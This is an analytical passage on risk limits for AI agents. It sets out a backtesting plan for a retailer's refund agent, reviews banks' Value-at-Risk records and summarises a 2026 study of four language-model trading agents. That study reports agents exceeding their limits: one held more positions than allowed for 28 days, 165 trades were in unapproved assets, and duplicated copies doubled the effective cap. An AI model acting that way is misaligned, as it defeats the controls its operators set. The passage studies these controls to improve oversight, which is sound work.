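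- the correct amount, the loss, and the date on which someone discovered the error
- for bulk refunds, the risk estimate and any harm at each step, with a saved state before the payment

It should fix the risk bands, the tests and the response to a failure before looking at any results. For ordinary refunds, it can audit 30 executed refunds a day for 100 days and also use 300 randomly chosen escalated ones, which staff have already reviewed. Within each band, it multiplies the number of cases by their average estimated risk to get the expected number of errors, then applies Kupiec's test with that average as *p*. With four bands, a cut-off of 6.24 for each keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%. The results might look like this:

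| Estimated risk | Cases checked | Average estimate | Errors expected | Errors found | Kupiec's statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 2,000 | 0.5% | 10 | 12 | 0.4 |
| 1% to 5% | 800 | 2.5% | 20 | 22 | 0.2 |
| 5% to 12.5% | 200 | 8% | 16 | 30 | 10.8 |
| Over 12.5% (escalated) | 300 | 25% | 75 | 69 | 0.7 |

The third band fails because its actual error rate is 15%, above the 12.5% limit. An average refund in it has an expected loss of $6, so it should have gone to a person, whose review costs $5. The retailer should escalate the whole band, recalibrate the estimator on the audited cases, and test it again on new cases before letting the agent decide these refunds again. If the escalated band had an error rate well under 12.5%, the retailer could have raised its threshold and saved on reviews.

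For the daily total, the company can update the stake from the shortfall test every evening and count exceptions once a quarter. In the amber zone, it might lower the daily cap on unreviewed refunds and look for a common cause. In the red zone, or if the stake reaches 20, it should send all refunds to staff until it finds the fault.

A person still decides bulk refunds, but the retailer can record what the agent would have paid and compare it with what the reviewer approved. This costs nothing extra and risks no money. One discrepancy in the first 513 bulk refunds would be enough to reject the 0.01% limit, while finding none would be inconclusive. After a change of model, instructions or tools, the retailer restarts the test of every band from zero. Audits can retest the bands for ordinary refunds within 100 days, plus the time late errors take to appear.

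## The record of such limits in banks and in deployed agents

Banks have the longest experience with limits based on their own risk estimates. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) reports that large banks began measuring the risk of their trading portfolios with Value-at-Risk in the early 1990s. A bank can set a maximum Value-at-Risk for its traders, who must reduce their positions if the estimate exceeds it. Regulators also base capital requirements on the estimate, so banks record it every day along with the profit or loss that followed.

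Over a year of about 250 trading days, a correct 99% estimate should produce two or three exceptions, and a correct 95% estimate about 13. Most banks have had far fewer in calm years, and many had far more in the 2007–2008 crisis.

### Too few exceptions in calm years

*How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) uses confidential daily figures from six large US banks for January 1998 to March 2000. Losses exceeded the banks' 99% value-at-risk estimates on fewer than 0.5% of days, rather than the expected 1%. At four of the banks, the average estimate ranged from 1.6 to more than three times the correct figure.

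*Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Perignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found an even larger gap at the six largest Canadian banks, which had two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, compared with an expected 74. Value-at-Risk estimates about 50% too high would produce that few exceptions if daily results followed a normal distribution.

Northstar Risk's *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015) counted exceptions in the annual filings of seven large banks and securities firms. From 2002 to 2006, the firms reported 12 in total, compared with an expected 141. Bear Stearns reported none in four years, when it should have had about 50.

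Part of the explanation is that banks compared Value-at-Risk, which covers only losses on the positions a bank holds, with daily results that also included fees and commissions. If a bank has a Value-at-Risk of $10 million, loses $12 million on its positions and earns $5 million in fees, it reports a loss of $7 million and no exception. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks tested their models on such results, which could lead them to accept a faulty model. Rules that took effect in 2013 require banks to leave fees and commissions out.

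Banks also have a reason to overestimate their risk. *Comments on “How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?”* (Manganelli, 2001) pointed out that supervisors penalise a bank for too many exceptions but not for too few.

This caution gave the banks little extra protection. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' estimates with those of a simple statistical model that used only each bank's past profits and losses, not its current positions. The simple model's estimates were lower on average, and losses exceeded them on about 1% of days, as intended. Yet losses exceeded the two sets of estimates by about the same amount, both in total and in the worst case.

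The simple model's estimates changed faster than the banks' own. Nearly all the exceptions came between August and October 1998, after Russia defaulted on its debt. In those months the simple model's estimates rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had exceptions, while the banks' own estimates were between 20% lower and 30% higher than in the previous three months. A refund limit with the same fault as the banks' estimates would send many harmless refunds to reviewers all year and hardly tighten when a fraud ring arrived.

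### The exceptions of 2007 and 2008

UBS had 16 exceptions at 99% in the third quarter of 2007, according to Risk.net's *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*. They were its first since 1998. By the end of the year it had 29. Northstar Risk's counts for other firms over 2007 and 2008 varied widely:

| Firm | Confidence level | Years of data | Exceptions expected | Exceptions reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
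| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2 | 5 | 34 |
| Bank of America | 99% | 2 | 5 | 16 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 1 | 13 | 27 |
| Morgan Stanley | 95% | 2 | 25 | 33 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 2 | 25 | 23 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 1 | 13 | 4 |

Lehman Brothers had the fewest exceptions relative to expectation, and it went bankrupt in September 2008. A count of exceptions tests whether a bank's risk estimates are right, not whether the bank can afford its risks. As Northstar Risk explains, a bank that doubles all its positions doubles both its estimates and its losses, so the number of exceptions stays the same. Risk.net's *Exceptions to the rule* concluded from the crisis that exceptions can't predict which banks will fail. Similarly, a refund agent's estimates can be perfectly calibrated while its operator lets it pay out more than the company can afford to lose.

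Some banks' estimates were more accurate. In *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, Chen and Zheng counted 47 exceptions, close to the expected 43, at five Canadian banks over a period that included the crisis, though results varied by bank.

O'Brien and Szerszen used daily data from five large US banks, from the early 2000s through the crisis. Before June 2007, most of the banks had almost no exceptions. Afterwards, three of them had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%. But over the whole period, the exception rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%.

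Suppose a bank has no exceptions for five years and then has them on 5% of days for one year. Its average is 0.83%, so it would pass Kupiec's test of the total. Tests for clustering rejected the estimates of all five banks. A retailer should therefore test its limit separately for ordinary weeks and for unusual ones, such as those with a product recall or a surge in fraud, because a good overall record may come entirely from the ordinary weeks.

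### Why exceptions came together

Three of the five banks used historical simulation. This method applies the market movements of past days to the bank's current positions and takes the loss exceeded on 1% of those days as the estimate. The banks used about three years of history on average. With 750 days of history, the estimate is roughly the eighth-worst loss.

Suppose the size of market movements suddenly doubles. With normally distributed results, losses now exceed the old estimate on about one day in eight. Each exception adds another bad day to the window and raises the estimate a little. About eight exceptions are needed before the eight worst days all come from the new conditions, which takes at least 65 trading days, or about three months. The banks also added new market data with an average delay of about a month.

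O'Brien and Szerszen found that the banks' profits and losses varied mostly from day to day and week to week, while their loss estimates changed over months. During the crisis, the average estimate at the two worst-performing banks was at most 30% of the loss those banks actually exceeded on one day in a hundred.

A model that responded to recent volatility did better. It still had too many exceptions in the crisis, but they no longer came in clusters. But it overreacted to single large losses, and in both periods the estimates of the three better banks tracked the size of the next day's profit or loss more closely than its own did. The banks' models drew useful information from current positions, which a model based only on past results can't do.

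The problem has continued. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reported that exceptions at US banks reached their highest level since 2021 in the quarter that included the US tariff announcement of April 2025.

### "25-standard deviation moves"

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, David Viniar, announced that one of the firm's hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. He blamed "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row."

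In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculate how rare a 25-sigma loss would be. One commentator had joked that such events should happen once in 100,000 years. Under a normal distribution, the chance of one on a given day is about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸, so the average wait is about 10¹³⁵ years. Dowd and colleagues argue that bad luck usually goes with incompetence, so investors don't have to decide which was to blame.

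With the heavier-tailed Student-t distribution used earlier for the retailer's losses, the wait would be about 290 years. That is far more believable for one day, but it doesn't explain several such days in a row. A much simpler explanation is that the model's standard deviation was too small for that month's conditions. Kay reports that when the Swiss franc rose sharply in January 2015, Viniar's successor described Goldman's experience as a "20-plus standard deviation" event.

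UBS made a different mistake and lost $19 billion on mortgage-backed securities in 2007. Many of these were AAA-rated tranches, the slices of a mortgage pool that take losses last. In *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis* (2009), Jorion explains that UBS's model treated them as ordinary AAA corporate bonds. Unlike such bonds, the tranches all lost value when house prices fell. The price history didn't show this risk because it covered only years of rising house prices.

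The error also led the bank to take on more of the risk that the model had missed. The tranches appeared to have almost no risk and paid more than other investments that looked equally safe, so units throughout the bank bought them in large amounts. An agent does something similar when it considers ten actions and chooses the one with the lowest estimated risk, although here a whole bank was choosing and had years to find the error. If a retailer's estimator underestimates the risk of one type of refund, and the retailer rewards its agent for refunds that go through without review, that type will probably become more common.

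Goldman Sachs did better when it used its estimates as a reason to look more closely. In December 2006 several of its indicators, including Value-at-Risk and its daily profits and losses, suggested that something was slightly wrong. People at the firm investigated, and in the summer of 2007 Goldman avoided the losses on mortgage securities that hit its rivals. This account, in The New York Times' *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), relies partly on an interview with Viniar, and one success at one bank is weak evidence. But escalation worked in this case even with an imperfect estimate, because people didn't need an exact one to start asking questions.

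### When many firms use the same limit

The economist Jón Daníelsson and his colleagues argued that limits based on Value-at-Risk can make a crisis worse. Suppose a bank's positions have a Value-at-Risk of $100 million, which is also its limit. If volatility rises by 25%, the estimate rises to $125 million, and the bank has to sell a fifth of its positions to get back within the limit. One bank selling hardly moves prices, but if every large bank holds similar positions and has a similar limit, they all sell at once. Prices fall, volatility rises further, and the banks have to sell again.

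The estimate is based on past prices, from a time when the banks weren't all selling. When banks sell to stay within their limits, they change the market whose risk they are estimating, so an estimate that was accurate for each bank separately can be wrong for all of them together.

In August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable quantitative funds lost between 5% and 30% (Khandani and Lo, 2007). In an analysis quoted in The New York Times' *The Quants Explain Disaster* (2007), Goldman attributed the price movements to funds reducing their borrowing in a market with few buyers, rather than to news about the companies whose shares they held. This supports the claim that firms with similar positions can cause each other's losses by selling together, but it doesn't show that Value-at-Risk limits made them sell.

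O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that the five banks in their study fit the theory. The banks' estimates rose together during the crisis, but this took months, and it isn't clear that such a slow rise could force the rapid selling the theory describes.

If they are right, the slow estimates that caused clusters of exceptions may also have protected the market from widespread forced sales. Faster estimates would reduce the clusters, but banks would sell sooner and closer to the same time. A single bank would probably prefer the faster estimate, while a regulator responsible for the whole market has to consider both effects.

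Agents could share limits in the same way. Suppose a thousand retailers buy the same refund agent and estimator from one supplier. If an unusual recall notice raises the estimated risk everywhere, all the agents will escalate cases at once, and any review company the retailers share will have a backlog. If a customer finds a complaint that the estimator wrongly rates as safe, the same complaint will work at every retailer. A backtest at one retailer wouldn't reveal either problem.

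### Banks that report their own risk

A bank's own estimate of its risk determines how much capital it needs, which gives the bank an incentive to under-report. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng) studied this incentive at 15 large global banks from 2002 to 2012. At the time, the capital charge was the estimate multiplied by a factor that ranged from 3 in the green zone to 4 in the red zone.

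Suppose the correct Value-at-Risk is $100 million and the bank reports $80 million. Its capital charge falls from $300 million to $240 million. If its results are normally distributed, it should then have about eight exceptions a year instead of 2.5. Eight exceptions raise the factor from 3 to 3.75, which brings the charge back to $300 million. The penalty roughly cancels the saving, but only after the exceptions have happened, so a bank that is short of capital now may still choose to underreport.

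The study's results are consistent with this. According to a digest by CFA Institute (2018), banks that already had enough exceptions to face a higher factor were more likely to underreport risk than banks with a clean record. Banks with less equity capital had more exceptions later. The self-reported estimates were least accurate when banks had little capital and systemic risk was high, which is when regulators most needed them.

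The banks averaged 0.62 exceptions a quarter, almost exactly what a correct 99% estimate would produce. As with the banks O'Brien and Szerszen studied, the average does not reveal the problem.

A retailer's incentive to accept low estimates is strongest when reviewers have a backlog, for example after Christmas, when unusual refunds may also be most common. Fixing the threshold and the estimator before the busy season would help, as would making someone outside the refund department responsible for both.

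### The change to expected shortfall

In 2016 the Basel Committee decided to base capital requirements on expected shortfall at 97.5% instead of Value-at-Risk at 99%. The two are almost identical for a normal distribution, at 2.34 and 2.33 standard deviations, but expected shortfall is higher for heavy-tailed losses. Banks also have to calculate it for a period of market stress, so a few calm years no longer lower the requirement as much.

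The new measure, expected shortfall, is harder to estimate than Value-at-Risk. When losses are heavy-tailed, it needs more data for the same accuracy. O'Brien and Szerszen calculated it from the five banks' past results. Their figures were reasonably close to the actual average losses beyond Value-at-Risk before the crisis, but too low during it. Using expected shortfall makes a bank take account of large losses, but the bank still has to know how likely those losses are.

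The requirement to use a stress period may be the more useful idea for agents. A retailer could set its threshold using the worst month on record instead of the most recent one. This would require more reviews in ordinary months, but if a fraud ring like an earlier one appeared, the limit wouldn't need three months of errors to adjust.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

The banks' record comes from better conditions than most agents will have. Market prices give a bank a daily result to check its risk estimates against, while many of an agent's errors are never discovered. Even so, the banks included fee income in those daily results, which made the check less accurate.

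The events in the banks' record are also far more common than the retailer's wrong bulk refunds, since a 99% limit should be exceeded on one day in a hundred. Banks have made estimates for much rarer events, but nobody can backtest those estimates. Jorion gives the example of Deutsche Bank, which reported at the end of 2007 that it needed €13,611 million to cover its losses in all but one year in 5,000. He thinks the true margin of error was several billion euros at best. The insurer AIG maintained until 2007 that it had $15 billion more than its own model required, and it later needed a government rescue of $170 billion.

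Banks can also usually respond after the estimate changes. Traders who are over their limit on Monday can sell on Tuesday, though perhaps at a bad price. An agent's limit has to apply before the agent acts, because a company can't withdraw an email that a stranger has read.

Finally, a Value-at-Risk limit covers a whole portfolio, in which gains on some positions offset losses on others, whereas correct refunds don't offset wrong ones. The retailer's closest equivalent is the daily limit on total losses. The banks' record provides little evidence on whether an estimator can identify which individual refunds will be wrong.

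### Four trading agents

AI trading agents are the closest case to the banks, because market prices show the result of every trade. Most studies of them concern profits. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 185 studies and found 80 that tested an agent's trades in a backtest, a simulation or a live market. Only 47 of those stated the trading costs they assumed.

In *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents stayed within their risk limits. They found no earlier evaluation that reported whether such controls held. They work for Hygentra AI, which runs the agents and sells the platform, but they published the trade records so that others can repeat the calculations.

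The four agents made 2,627 trades between 12 February and 27 August 2026, mostly in cryptocurrencies. For each trade, a language model chose the asset, the direction, a profit target and a stop (the loss at which the trade should close). Ordinary software then executed the trade and closed it at the stop. About 82% of the trades were simulated at live prices. The other 483 were real orders, all placed after 20 July.

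| Agent's strategy | Trades | Share of losses within the stops | Average return per trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 178 | 99.6% | +0.836% |
| Trend-following | 593 | 99.1% | +0.062% |
| Breakout | 349 | 98.1% | +0.028% |
| Momentum | 1,507 | 95.7% | −0.043% |
| All four | 2,627 | 97.5% | +0.050% |

The 97.5% is a share of the money lost, so it doesn't show how many trades went past their stops or by how much. If 1,000 trades each had a 1% stop and lost 1.025%, every trade would have gone past its stop, but the figure would still be about 97.6%. It would also be about 97.6% if 1,000 trades with the same stop lost exactly 1% and one more lost 26%. The number of large overruns is therefore more informative. About 20 losing trades (1.5%) lost more than 1.5 times the declared amount, and about 11 (0.8%) lost more than twice the declared amount.

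Depending on the agent, 23% to 51% of losing trades went past the stop, usually by a trivial amount. Excluding overshoots of 0.05 percentage points or less, the share was 1.7% to 12.5%. Human traders often set wider stops or trade more frequently after losses, but the agents did neither.

Each agent was allowed to hold at most five positions at a time. The one long breach of a limit occurred in one of 24 runs, when the reversal agent held up to seven positions and stayed above five for 28 days. The limit was part of the instructions that configured the agent. A working check in the trading software would have blocked the sixth position.

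Two other facts in the report suggest gaps in the limits, although Naja and colleagues don't count them as breaches. The agents made 165 trades, about 6% of the total, in two cryptocurrencies that weren't on their approved list, and none of the five tests of rule-following covered the list. From May, each agent ran as two copies, each with its own limit of five positions, so an agent could hold ten and still pass the test. Nearly a third of the second copy's trades opened while the first copy already held the same asset in the same direction.

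Someone disabled the stops during an infrastructure change, and they stayed off from 13 to 25 August, about a third of the period with real orders. Those days included the two largest daily price movements since the agents had started trading, rises in Bitcoin of 7.1% and 7.3%. The only larger movement in the report's price data, a fall of 14%, came a week before the first trade. The evidence that stops contain losses therefore comes mainly from simulated trades in moderate conditions. A simulated trade can also close at a price that a real order might not get in a sell-off.

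Most of this evidence is about caps enforced by software. A stop sets the size of an acceptable loss and works the same way whether the model gives the trade a 90% or a 10% chance of success. Limiting the size of losses was not enough to make the momentum agent profitable. It kept 95.7% of its losses within its stops and still lost money overall. If every losing trade had closed exactly at its stop, the agent's average return would have improved only from −0.043% to −0.023%.

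The report doesn't give any probabilities that the agents stated before trading, but their results imply how high those probabilities would have had to be. Given the average size of its wins and losses, the momentum agent needed to win 44.6% of its trades to break even. If it traded only when it expected a profit, it would have put its chances at least that high on average, but it won 42.5%. The 95% interval runs from 40.1% to 45.0%, which includes the break-even rate, so 1,507 trades are too few to establish that the agent was too optimistic in choosing trades. At the same win rate, that would take about 2,100 independent trades, and more in practice because many of the agent's positions overlapped.
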